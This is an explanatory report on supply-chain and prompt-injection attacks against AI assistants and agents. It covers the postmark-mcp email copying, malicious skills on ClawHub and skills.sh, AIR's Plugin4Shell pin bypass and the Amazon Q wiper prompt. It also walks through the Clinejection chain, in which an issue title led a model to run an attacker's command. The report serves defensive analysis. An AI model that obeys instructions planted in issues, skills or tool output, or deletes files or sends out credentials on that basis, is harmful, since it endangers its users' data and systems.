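The server's code added the extra recipient after the model made an ordinary request to send an email, so Koi overstates the model's role when it describes the assistant as sending these copies without question. A better model would not have noticed, and a confirmation window showing the complete request would have looked normal. The copies seem to have gone out through Postmark with the genuine emails. If so, running the server behind Docker's MCP gateway, which can restrict a server's network access, would probably not have blocked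 them.

This attack was real, but its scale is uncertain. ThaiCERT counts 1,643 total downloads before the package disappeared from npm. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* reports Koi's estimate, based on weekly downloads, that between 3,000 and 15,000 emails may have been exposed, but says the real number may be smaller. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release, so many of the downloads may have been of the harmless versions.

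The package stayed on users' machines after it was removed from npm. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025) advises anyone who had used it since mid-September to uninstall it, replace any passwords or keys sent through it, and search their email logs for the hidden copies.

A hostile server can similarly show harmless tool descriptions until the user approves it and then replace them. Invariant had warned of this five months earlier, calling it a "rug pull", and recommended that assistants store a fingerprint of each description and check it for changes. That check would not have caught `postmark-mcp` if only its code had changed, so users would also have needed to pin the server to a version they had reviewed.

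### Who is responsible for making MCP safe

Assistants start local MCP servers by running a command from their settings, a method known as STDIO. In April 2026 a dispute began over this method. The security company OX Security argued that it was a flaw in MCP's design, because any product that lets an outsider influence the command also lets the outsider run code.

OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that the company's researchers ran commands on six live platforms and identified more than ten high- or critical-severity flaws with the same cause. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, called the findings "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure".

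According to OX Security, Anthropic replied that the behaviour was by design and that developers were responsible for checking what goes into the command. VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* notes that this wording is OX Security's. Anthropic itself said only "expected" on the record and did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* summarises ARMO's defence of the design. ARMO, another security company, argues that starting a local server is no more dangerous than downloading a repository or installing an npm package, and that companies should treat MCP servers with the same caution. The article also points out that nobody has verified OX Security's totals, and that automated downloads inflate figures such as the 150 million.

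ARMO's comparison is fair when a user chooses to install a server, because installing any program means running its author's code. It does not fit a website that lets a visitor's text reach the command, because the website's owner never chose to run the visitor's program. OX Security's product looks for settings of this kind "where user input is present". Such a website's developers should block that input whether or not MCP has a design flaw. But if developers of so many products made the same mistake, a safer default in MCP would probably prevent more harm than asking each developer to avoid it.

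Shaikh and Montaruli met similar disagreement when they sent four organisations five reports of problems with tool descriptions and changes to tools. The organisations rejected all five. LangChain, the most widely downloaded framework in the study, replied that its library "is not the appropriate place for any sort of validation". Microsoft answered that an attacker would already need to control the MCP server, and that its AutoGen documentation describes such servers as trusted. The framework company deepset took a similar view but agreed to make the risks clearer in its documentation.

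The maintainers of MCP's official development kit wrote that "the protection against rug-pulls is host-side review of tool calls", meaning review in the assistant's own software. Such review can catch an attack only if the call contains something suspicious and the software shows it. In Invariant's first experiment, Cursor hid the stolen key from the person reviewing the call, and in the `postmark-mcp` case the call contained nothing suspicious.

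## Skill marketplaces: ClawHub and skills.sh

A skill consists of instructions that users install for their assistant to follow, so an attacker who writes one doesn't have to hide instructions in a field meant for something else, as an attacker who poisons a tool description does. In 2026 attackers exploited this on two public marketplaces, ClawHub and skills.sh.

### Why a skill is hard to classify

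Anthropic released the skill format for Claude on 16 October 2025, according to Cano Gabarda's *Agent Skills* (2026). Many other assistants now accept it. Each skill has a folder with a main file, `SKILL.md`, which may refer to other documents in the folder.

The assistant reads the main file, `SKILL.md`, in full only when a task matches the skill's description, and it opens the other files only if the instructions refer to them. A user who reads only `SKILL.md` before installing a skill can therefore miss a file that the assistant will read weeks later.

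A skill looks like documentation, but a sentence in it can lead the model to request a command that runs with the user's permissions. A code scanner can miss that sentence, and a reader may see only a routine instruction to install a component, with no sign of whether the component is safe.

Olejnik, in *Supply-chain risk of agentic AI*, argues that skills are executable code and notes that shell instructions run before the model reasons about them. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, writes that nothing separates a skill's text from the assistant's authority, so installing a malicious skill gives it "complete control over the agent's identity". That is the worst case, since a model may ignore a harmful instruction and the assistant may have to ask the user before running a command.

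Some skills are harmful without containing or installing any malware. VirusTotal (2026), a service that checks files for malware, describes one called wake-up, which was billed as a "collective consciousness" for AI assistants. Its text directed the assistant to recruit other assistants, and it counted the "infections" each assistant caused. VirusTotal compares it to a pyramid-style sales scheme.

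A skill's author can write anything in its description, so users can't rely on it to tell them what the skill will do. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* adds that anyone can call a skill "official" and that two skills can share a name. It also quotes Anthropic's advice to use skills "only from trusted sources", which is hard to follow on a marketplace where most authors are strangers.

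### ClawHub: malware presented as a prerequisite

OpenClaw, formerly Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and control through chat apps. Many users connect it to their email, calendar and notes. ClawHub is its marketplace for skills.

At the start of February 2026, Koi (2026) checked all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov did the audit with an OpenClaw assistant and validated each finding. Koi attributes 335 of the malicious skills to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc.

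These 335 skills promised things like video summaries, cryptocurrency tracking or automatic updates. Their documentation looked professional, but a section headed "Prerequisites" led users to install malware by claiming that the skill needed another program to work. Windows users were told to download a password-protected archive, because the password kept antivirus scanners from looking inside. Mac users were told to copy a script from a web page and paste it into the Terminal, the window for typing commands.

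On Windows, the malware recorded keystrokes and could capture passwords and access keys. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer takes:

- passwords saved in the system and in web browsers;
- the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet;
- Telegram chats and login sessions;
- private keys for logging in to other machines;
- files from the desktop and documents folders.

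The attackers seem to have been after cryptocurrency in particular, since about a third of the skills were tools for handling it. Koi's breakdown is approximate, because its categories add up to 345 skills, not 335.

In Koi's account of the Mac attack, the user carries out the installation. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) compares the method to ClickFix, which uses a fake error message or verification page to persuade people to run a harmful command themselves. A model that resisted every prompt injection would not have protected someone who followed the instructions by hand. An assistant with permission to run commands might also have installed the "prerequisite" itself, giving the user even less chance to notice.

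The other six skills worked differently. Two searched a betting market as promised, but the same code also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Three offered a fake login tool. The last was disguised as a weather tool and sent OpenClaw's file of passwords and keys to webhook.site, the website that Antigravity's browser tool was allowed to visit by default.

ClawHavoc was a real criminal campaign, and others besides Koi found it. According to Unit 42, Trend Micro separately confirmed that ClawHub skills were distributing Atomic Stealer. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) reported malicious skills there at about the same time. The number of victims is unknown, and Koi does not name any. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* gives one of the few figures for a single skill, nearly 100 installations of a fake ClawHub tool.

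### Why the counts differ

SlowMist, a blockchain security company, later counted 472 malicious skills on ClawHub. Koi raised its count to 824 by 16 February, when the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, but the marketplace had almost quadrupled, so the share of skills that were malicious fell.

Other companies found very different shares of malicious skills. Bitdefender found malicious payloads in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed, according to Unit 42. Snyk (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, or about 2%. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) reports that the security company ESET scanned far more skills.

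| Count | Skills checked | Malicious | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Koi, early February 2026 | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
| Koi, by 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 | about 7.7% |
| Snyk, February | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| ESET, March | 60,000 | about 600 | about 1% |
| ESET, May | almost 900,000 | over 3,000 | about 0.3% |

The companies looked at different collections of skills and had different standards for calling a skill malicious, so the table does not show that skills became safer. ClawHub was also unusual in early February because one campaign had just flooded the small marketplace with near-identical skills.

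Reports sometimes fail to distinguish malicious skills from risky ones. Snyk writes that a recently installed skill has a 13% chance of containing a critical security flaw, about seven times the share it confirmed as malicious. ESET lists commands and file access among the capabilities it found, but these are also normal in legitimate skills.

### What ClawHub changed

OpenClaw's creator responded within days by letting users report suspicious skills, according to Secure Blink. OpenClaw then arranged for VirusTotal to scan the skills on ClawHub. Trail of Bits, a security research company, reports in *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) that by June VirusTotal was checking skills for known malware and using a language model to analyse their code, and that a separate model also checked each skill. The company got a malicious skill past both VirusTotal and the separate model on its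 first attempt.

User reports have a more basic limitation, because someone has to install a skill or study it closely before reporting it. Reports would probably get a crude copy removed quickly but do little against a skill that works as promised and steals data in the background.

Koi responded with a skill called Clawdex, which checks other skills against Koi's list of malicious ones. Users can get it from ClawHub, but by mid-February attackers were also publishing fake security scanners there, so a user looking for protection could easily have installed malware. ESET found scanner skills elsewhere that performed only basic checks and gave users a false sense of safety.

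### skills.sh: clean copies that turned malicious

The ClawHavoc skills pointed to malware from the start, as far as Koi reports. On skills.sh, an attacker published harmless skills and changed them after people started installing them.

The cloud company Vercel runs skills.sh, which lists more than a million skills according to Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*. The attacker controlled the GitHub repository that held their skills. Editing the repository changed what the next user would install, while the listing kept its name and install count.

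Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reconstructs the campaign, which imitated two popular AI tools, Paperclip and Browser Use. The attacker copied Paperclip's code, including the genuine skills that come with it.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 July | The attacker copies Paperclip's repository to a GitHub organisation with a similar name |
| 5 July | skills.sh shows the first installs of the copied skills, which are still clean |
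| 6 July | The attacker adds malicious code elsewhere in the repository |
| 11 July | The attacker adds a harmful installation guide to the skills, which reach eighth place on the site's list of trending skills |
| 13 and 20 July | The attacker publishes two malicious packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python code |
| 1 August | Zenity Labs notices the skills |
| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub remove them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report |

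Each skill's main file described a legitimate task. The harmful instruction was in the installation guide, which an assistant would open only if it had to install or start Paperclip. The skills also referred to one another, so a skill whose own text was harmless could lead the assistant to the guide. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported version and warned against the real package.

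The attacker used code as well as persuasion. The code added on 6 July ran when someone used certain functions of the copied software, whatever the model did. From 30 July, installing that software could also start the malware.

The malware searched more than 100 locations for credentials, including keys for cloud services, databases and code repositories, and the settings of AI coding tools. Zenity Labs ran the skills in a contained environment and saw the malware arrive and collect credentials. The test is good evidence of what the malware did, but it doesn't show how many people had their credentials stolen.

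Security researchers spotted the first PyPI package in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious. People have searched PyPI for malicious packages for years, and its scanners check for harmful code, whereas part of the skills attack was a paragraph in a guide. Even so, anyone who opened the right file could have read the harmful command in plain text.

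Zenity (2026) announced its research and AI Total, a free service that tests skills by running them, at the Black Hat security conference on 6 August. The findings support testing skills this way, so they also help promote the service.

### Why 1.7 million installs are not 1.7 million people

By 2 August, skills.sh showed more than 1.7 million installs for the copied Paperclip skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* calls these "downloads" in its headline. The article explains that the figure does not count unique users and that nobody knows how many people the attack harmed.

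Zenity Labs cautions that the install total may overstate how many people installed the skills. Vercel counts installs, so one person who installs a skill on three machines counts three times. The total also includes several skills that shared a repository and referred to one another, so many people probably installed them together.

The figures for 11 July suggest that each installation of the set added one to all six skills' counters. The most popular skill had 7,800 installs that day, and all six together had 46,600, an average of just under 7,800 each. Skills installed separately would be unlikely to have such similar counts. Zenity Labs also reports that several individual counters stood near 300,000 by August. The set may therefore have had closer to 300,000 installations than 1.7 million, and even the lower figure may include repeat installations and installations by automated systems.

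Even a real installation did not always lead to theft. Someone who installed a skill before 11 July got a clean copy, although a later update could have replaced it. After that date, an assistant that never needed to install or start Paperclip might not have opened the harmful guide. But one successful theft from a company's build server could do more damage than hundreds of thefts from hobbyists.

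Removing the skills from skills.sh did not remove them from users' machines. Zenity Labs warned, according to TechRadar, that people who installed them have to delete them by hand. They should also replace any credentials the malware could have reached, unless they can be sure it didn't run.

### AIR's experiment with a harmless skill

In June 2026 AIR, a security company, showed that a skill's behaviour can change without any change to its files. AIR published a web-design skill that contained no malicious code but relied on outside content that AIR controlled. After people installed the skill, AIR changed that content so that their assistants sent AIR the user's email address. The change had no other effect. AIR says it reached about 26,000 assistants this way, some of them on corporate accounts.

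The Hacker News (2026) explains how AIR made the skill look trustworthy. After a few days, AIR got it accepted into a GitHub collection of 156 skills. The collection had about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users give to projects they like, so people who had starred it before the skill was added appeared to endorse the skill too. AIR also advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who are less likely than programmers to inspect a skill.

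The experiment is partly verifiable. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traced the submission, its review and the file on GitHub, and found the file still publicly available on 23 September. Hoppe observes that an honest author might have written almost the same instructions, because a new tool's documentation changes often and it makes sense to consult the latest version; the only problem was who controlled the documentation.

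No one outside AIR has confirmed the figure of 26,000 or the corporate accounts. If the figure is right, it means more than an install count, because AIR counted only assistants that had sent it an address. But AIR sells protection against this kind of attack, and The Hacker News points out that AIR's report ended with a pitch for its own marketplace.

AIR's description has also become more dramatic. According to The Hacker News, AIR claimed in June that it could have taken full control of every assistant. By September, AIR's *Plugin4Shell* stated that the company had "seized control of over 26,000 agents". AIR did get the assistants to run its script, but what a real attacker could have done depended on each assistant's permissions.

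The headline of Constantin (2026), *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, also overstates the result, since AIR tested only some scanners, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's. These scanners examined the files that AIR submitted, which were harmless. Trail of Bits had independently bypassed several of the same scanners three weeks earlier.

### SkillJacking: a demonstration, not a crime wave

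An honest author can also lose control of content that a skill depends on. AIR called its next study SkillJacking and later summarised the result as 925 skills "hijacked out from under their maintainers, affecting 134,000 agents". That wording could easily be read as describing a criminal campaign.

The takeovers were a demonstration by AIR itself. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Air* explains that the 925 skills fetched prompts and software from dead links, and that AIR gained control of what they fetched by registering those links. Neither account attributes the takeovers to criminals. Sequoia Capital has invested in AIR, so its account is not independent confirmation of the numbers.

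The 134,000 figure also measures something different from the 26,000. Sequoia Capital describes it as the number of assistants that had installed the affected skills. Some may never have used the skill again, and an assistant that fetched nothing from AIR would have been exposed to an attack but not under AIR's control in any practical sense.

CraftedSignal's *Agent Skill Marketplace Supply Chain Attack via GitHub Account Hijacking* (2026) provides separate evidence of the weakness. When skill authors rename their GitHub accounts, the old names can become available for someone else to claim. A marketplace that still links to the old address may then deliver the new owner's files under the original author's listing. In March, 121 skills in seven repositories were open to takeover this way. AIR's count of 925 is far higher, but it is also broader because it includes skills that fetched something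 from a dead link.

### The gap between what is reviewed and what later runs

A review of a skill covers particular files at a particular time. The attacker on skills.sh changed the files after the review, while AIR changed only what the files referred to. In a takeover like SkillJacking, the reviewer may have been right about the author, but someone else now controls the content.

These problems need different checks. A marketplace that scanned every new version might have caught the guide added on 11 July, but it would have had no new version of AIR's skill to scan. A company can also keep its own reviewed copies of skills, which protects it from later edits and lost GitHub accounts, but a saved copy of AIR's skill would still have fetched the outside content.

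To close that route, a company would have to save the outside documents along with the skill, or reject skills that fetch instructions while they run. Saved documents go out of date, and rejecting these skills would exclude many honest ones that link to outside pages. According to The Hacker News, Anthropic already warns in its documentation that such pages can change after a review.

Pinning a skill to one reviewed version has the same limit, and it protects against later edits only if the assistant installs that version. AIR reported in September that four major coding assistants could fail to do this with plugins.

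## Plugin4Shell: reviewed plugins replaced after approval

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed a flaw it named Plugin4Shell, which let an attacker replace a plugin's code after a marketplace reviewed and approved it. The flaw affected Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex. All four requested the approved version of a plugin, but none checked which version they received.

The fault was in the software that installs plugins, not in the AI model (ilsoftware.it, *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*).

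### What a pin promises

A plugin marketplace is essentially a catalogue. Digital Matters' *A Pinned Coding-Agent Plugin Is Not Always Pinned* (2026) explains that each entry lists where to fetch a plugin, often from a Git repository. Whoever controls that repository can change the code at any time.

Red Hat (2026) warns that someone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever is on the repository's default branch at that moment. The default branch is the named line of work in a repository that people get unless they ask for another.

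Git gives each commit a hash, a string of 40 characters that it calculates from the project's files and history. Changing one letter in one file produces a different hash, so a hash identifies one exact state of the repository. A marketplace can review a plugin at a particular commit and put that commit's hash in the catalogue entry, which pins the plugin to that commit. If the author later adds malicious code, the new commit has a different hash, and assistants should keep installing the reviewed commit.

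According to Digital Matters, GitHub's documentation for the command-line version of Copilot describes pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes to a branch. Users depend heavily on this promise because plugins run with all of the user's permissions and without a sandbox. Red Hat adds that users consent only to the installation. One of the plugin's skills may then invoke a command that runs a script, which contacts an MCP server, without the user approving any of these steps individually.

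### A branch named after a commit

The assistants asked Git for the pinned commit by its hash. But Git accepts branch names in the same place as hashes, and a branch can have almost any name, including one that looks exactly like a hash. When a name matches both a branch and a commit, Git chooses the branch, as Constantin explains. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could use this to substitute different code:

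1. The marketplace reviews a harmless version of the plugin and pins its hash.
2. The attacker gives a branch of malicious code that hash as its name and makes it the default branch.
3. A user's assistant asks for the pinned hash, and Git supplies the code on the branch.
4. The assistant reports that it has installed the pinned version.

The catalogue entry remains correct throughout. An administrator who compared the pin with the marketplace's review would find the same hash in both places.

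Gemini CLI had a different version of the problem. It downloaded the right commit, but then referred to it by the name Git uses for whatever it has just downloaded. If an attacker gave the default branch the same name, Gemini CLI would install that branch instead.

A final check blocks both routes. After Git puts the files in place, the assistant looks up the hash of the commit it actually has and stops if that hash differs from the pinned one. Constantin writes that the fix takes one line of code. Unlike a prompt injection filter, the check doesn't depend on judging whether anything looks suspicious.

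### Why an installed plugin could change by itself

AIR calls Plugin4Shell a "zero-click" flaw because automatic updates can trigger it without the victim doing anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeats the unsafe request to Git, according to AIR, quoted in Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*.

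An attacker could therefore start with a harmless plugin and wait for people to install it. When the marketplace approved a harmless new version, it would replace the old hash in the catalogue with the new version's hash. The assistants would then try to fetch the new version and could receive the attacker's branch instead. People who had chosen a reviewed plugin and kept it up to date would get the malicious code without being asked or warned.

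AIR names only Claude Code and Codex as products that update plugins this way by default. Users of Copilot and Gemini CLI may have had to install or update a plugin themselves, so "zero-click" may overstate the danger to them. Copilot and Gemini CLI were also the only two products without a fix when AIR published.

### Which repository hosts allowed the substitution

The attack also depended on where the plugin's author hosted the code. Help Net Security quotes AIR's finding that GitHub rejects branch names that look like full commit hashes. The hosting service Bitbucket and Git servers that companies run themselves allow such names. Plugins on GitHub were therefore safe from this substitution in Claude Code, Codex and Copilot. GitHub's rule didn't protect Gemini CLI, because the attack on it didn't need such a branch.

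To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to control a plugin that the victim used, and for three of the four assistants the plugin also had to come from a host that allowed hash-like names. AIR's claim that anyone who installs plugins from a marketplace in one of these assistants "is exposed" is therefore too broad. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline are assistants that contained the flaw. The number an attacker could have reached depends on how many pinned plugins come from outside GitHub.

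An attacker could gain control of a plugin by writing it or by taking over someone else's repository. AIR points to its earlier work on both, the web-design skill and the SkillJacking takeovers. These were separate demonstrations and neither involved replacing a pinned plugin, though AIR claims in Help Net Security that "the chain is proven end to end". GitHub's ban on hash-like names would also hinder an attacker who took over an abandoned GitHub account, unless the victim used Gemini CLI.

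AIR argues that a marketplace cannot fully solve the problem, because the assistant resolves the pin on the user's machine. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on GitHub, but this would exclude hosts the assistants officially support and would not help Gemini CLI users. AIR also says that customers of its own marketplace and filter were not affected. This is compatible with its argument if those products do more than list plugins, but AIR has an obvious interest in making the claim.

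### How the four vendors responded

AIR found the flaw in May 2026, built working attacks against all four assistants and told the vendors in June. Two vendors had fixed it by the time AIR published.

| Assistant | Vendor's response | Position at disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Added the check in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Fixed |
| Codex | Added the check in version 0.146.0, released by early August | Fixed |
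| GitHub Copilot | Said that GitHub blocks branch names that imitate hashes | No fix in Copilot |
| Gemini CLI | Retired the product | No fix planned |

Anthropic fixed Claude Code without telling users. Digital Matters found no mention of the new check in the nine release notes for version 2.1.179, which cover topics such as dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed. Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June, so the public has only AIR's account of which version contains it. Most users would have had the fix three months before the disclosure because of automatic updates. Companies that read release notes to decide when to update would have seen no reason to install this version quickly.

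OpenAI was more open. Its changelog for version 0.146.0 describes the missing check in an entry called "Verify Git plugin SHA checkouts", which is evidence from outside AIR that the flaw existed. AIR tested the fix and confirmed it on 12 August. *Codex CLI v0.146.1 Least-Privilege Runtime* (Vaughan, 2026) dates the next version to 5 August, so users had at least six weeks to update before AIR published. Codex had reached version 0.169.1 by 18 November, according to Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes*, and anyone who has updated since the summer should have the check.

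GitHub disputed how much the flaw mattered for Copilot. According to ilsoftware.it, GitHub said its platform prevents anyone from creating branches or tags (fixed names for particular commits) that imitate hashes. AIR replied that Copilot also supports repositories hosted elsewhere. GitHub's statement is accurate about its own platform but doesn't address AIR's point, because GitHub can't control which names Bitbucket allows. The documentation's guarantee about pinned plugins was therefore reliable only for plugins hosted on GitHub. A company that uses Copilot could avoid the known attack by accepting only those plugins.

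Google told AIR on 4 August that it had deprecated Gemini CLI and would not fix the flaw. Digital Matters notes that Google had moved consumer users to its newer assistant, Antigravity, in June. Anyone who still has Gemini CLI remains exposed. Help Net Security reports that Antigravity lacks the pinning system that the attack relies on. That removes this flaw, but Antigravity needs another way to stop plugins from changing after review.

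Plugin4Shell was also easy to miss for companies that rely on CVE listings and vendor advisories. The Hacker News reported that by 18 September the flaw had no CVE number and none of the four vendors had published an advisory. Digital Matters found neither when it checked the vendors' pages on 27 September. Docker had likewise fixed Ask Gordon without a CVE number or a security notice.

### No known victims

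AIR's attacks were demonstrations, and no public report describes a real attack using Plugin4Shell. On 26 October, *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reviewed the flaw alongside several real incidents but connected none of them to Plugin4Shell. In one incident, reported by the security company Mandiant, an attacker hijacked a coding assistant's session at a software company, and the assistant then recommended a poisoned package. The article mentions no fix for Copilot since the disclosure, and it is unclear whether Microsoft, which owns GitHub, has released one.

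The lack of known victims is only modest reassurance, because a victim's assistant would have recorded a successful installation of the pinned commit. To find out whether an attacker had replaced a plugin, a company would have to compare the files on its machines with the commit that the marketplace approved. Updating to the fixed version of an assistant does not show whether an earlier version installed the wrong code.

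Where the check is still missing, Trent recommends turning off automatic updates. This would stop plugins from changing in the background, but a new installation could still fetch the wrong code. Digital Matters recommends controlling who can add new plugin sources and knowing which repositories the pins refer to. A company that does this can at least see which plugins come from hosts that allow hash-like names.

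### Was this the first supply chain vulnerability?

AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem". It argues that earlier security research focused on the model or the assistant, whereas this flaw affects the marketplaces that distribute plugins.

Attackers had been using such channels for at least a year. Users got `postmark-mcp`, the malicious n8n nodes and the ClawHavoc skills from public registries or marketplaces. AIR could fairly answer that these were attacks and not vulnerabilities, since the attackers published harmful material that people installed, and needed no software flaw.

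Even on that narrower meaning, the claim is hard to defend. Canyon Road, a security vendor, lists Cursor's CVE-2025-54136 among the flaws of August 2025. That flaw let an attacker change an MCP server's command after a user had approved it. Plugin4Shell did something very similar to plugins. The Cursor flaw affected shared repositories rather than a marketplace, so AIR might exclude it too. But in March 2026, abandoned GitHub names left 121 skills open to takeover because of a weakness in how marketplaces delivered skills.

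Pillar Security describes an earlier supply-chain attack that also reached several assistants at once. The attacker broke into the system that builds Trivy, a security scanner, stole credentials for a marketplace, and then published a malicious VS Code extension. The extension started Claude, Codex, Gemini, Copilot and Kiro with as few restrictions as possible and prompted them to collect and send out login keys.

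AIR's reasoning is also inconsistent, because it distinguishes Plugin4Shell from flaws in the assistant but says that only a change to the assistant can fix it. The check was missing from the assistant's own software, and the flaws that Check Point found in Claude Code were also in the assistant itself.

AIR also calls the flaw unique because "every major lab made it". A few months earlier, researchers at the security company Wiz had found one flaw, GhostApproval, in six coding assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* explains that GhostApproval used symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. A malicious repository could include a link that looked like an ordinary settings file but led to a sensitive file outside the project. The user might approve a harmless-looking edit while the assistant changed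 the sensitive file.

The vendors disagreed about GhostApproval as well. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed it. Anthropic rejected the report because the user had trusted the folder and approved the edit. Newer versions of Claude Code, however, check where a link leads. ITPro reports no evidence that attackers used GhostApproval.

Trent calls Plugin4Shell "a classic supply-chain failure in a new wrapper", which is a fairer description than AIR's. But it differs from the earlier cases because it defeated a pin to an exact, reviewed commit. A working pin would have protected people who had a clean skill from skills.sh or an early version of `postmark-mcp`, whereas Plugin4Shell put people at risk who had already pinned their plugins.

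## Compromised releases: Cline, LiteLLM and scanner images on Docker Hub

Plugin4Shell let an attacker swap a reviewed plugin for other code. Attackers can also publish their own version of a product under its name if they obtain the credentials its developers use to release it. Users who download the product from its official source then get the attacker's version. Between July 2025 and April 2026, this happened to the coding assistants Amazon Q and Cline, two security scanners, and LiteLLM, a library that many AI applications depend on.

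### Amazon Q: an instruction to delete everything

In July 2025 someone planted a malicious prompt in the VS Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, the coding assistant from Amazon's cloud business, AWS. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with 'wiper' prompt* (2025), the person claimed to have submitted a pull request on 13 July and received "admin credentials on a silver platter". AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to a GitHub token with too many permissions in the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and AWS released that code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July.

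The prompt told the assistant to delete the user's local files and then their AWS resources, including stored data, servers and login accounts. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt described this as cleaning the system.

A syntax error stopped the code from running, so it is unknown whether the model would have followed the instructions. The damage would also have depended on what the user's AWS login allowed. SC Media's figure of more than 964,000 installs covers the extension's whole history, so it does not show how many people received 1.84.0. AWS withdrew that version and released 1.85.0. According to Johnivan (2025), in *Hacker Exposes Amazon Q Security Flaws Using Covert Code*, the attacker wanted to warn users about weak security.

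In early 2026, a malicious Trivy extension prompted several coding assistants to collect login keys in order to steal data. GCVE's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), published on 5 March, lists only version 1.8.12 as affected. OSV's *Malicious code in aquasecurityofficial.trivy-vulnerability-scanner* (2026) adds 1.8.13, in which the attacker refined the malicious code. Anyone who checked only for the version in the CVE entry could have missed 1.8.13.

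### Cline: from an issue title to publishing credentials

Cline is an open-source coding assistant available as an editor extension or as a command-line program from npm. On 21 December 2025 its developers added an AI system to sort new GitHub issues and write a first response. The system used Claude and ran on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated tasks, called workflows, for a repository.

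According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, anyone with a GitHub account could start this workflow by opening an issue, and the model could run commands. The workflow had few permissions of its own. It could read Cline's code but not change it, and the only secret it could reach directly was a key for Anthropic's models.

The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes an indirect route from there to the credentials for publishing Cline:

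1. The attacker opens an issue with instructions in its title. The workflow puts the title straight into the model's context.
2. The model runs a command that installs the attacker's code on the machine running the workflow.
3. That code tampers with the repository's cache, a store of downloaded components that all its workflows share. It fills the cache until GitHub discards the genuine entries, then adds altered ones in their place.
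4. During the night, another workflow builds a test version of Cline. It loads the altered components, which steal the publishing tokens.

These tokens were meant for nightly test versions, but they could also publish finished ones. The two editor marketplaces tie a token to a publisher, npm ties it to a package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

Khan tested the first two steps on a copy of the repository. Claude Opus 4.5 ran the command in every attempt, although Khan does not say how many there were. The later steps relied on a known technique, which Khan had already built into a public tool and used in other projects.

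Rizwan accepts that giving a model command access in this setting was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands. Restricting the workflow's own permissions did not help much, because the cache connected it to a workflow with far more valuable secrets.

### A missed report and the wrong token

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach Cline, by email and through its chief executive's social media account. Cline did not act until Khan published the details more than five weeks later.

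| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting workflow |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw |
| 31 January – 3 February | Nightly builds fail in a way that suggests someone has tampered with the cache |
| 9 February | Khan publishes the flaw, and Cline removes the workflow within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous person tells Khan that stolen Cline credentials still work |
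| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked all the old tokens |
| 17 February, 11:26 UTC | Someone publishes an unauthorised version of Cline, 2.3.0, on npm |
| 17 February, 19:23 UTC | Cline publishes a clean version, 2.4.0 |

Cline was mistaken on 11 February because its staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked npm's management page for their organisation, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there. Cline now tests whether old credentials still work.

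StepSecurity, a security company, noticed the unauthorised release within 14 minutes, according to Likhith (2026), but it stayed available for about eight hours. It had about 4,000 downloads, though npm download counts don't measure how many people were affected.

The attacker had added one line to the package, an installation script that also installed the latest version of OpenClaw, the assistant whose marketplace had contained many malicious skills earlier that month. Cline itself was unchanged, and the editor extensions were unaffected. Cline's advisory, which OSV reproduces, calls OpenClaw a legitimate project that users had not agreed to install.

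Updating Cline did not remove OpenClaw, so users had to uninstall it separately. Rizwan writes that OpenClaw "does not pose a security risk". That understates the risk of an assistant that can run commands, though users who never set it up were probably in little danger. The attacker could just as easily have used the same script to install a credential stealer.

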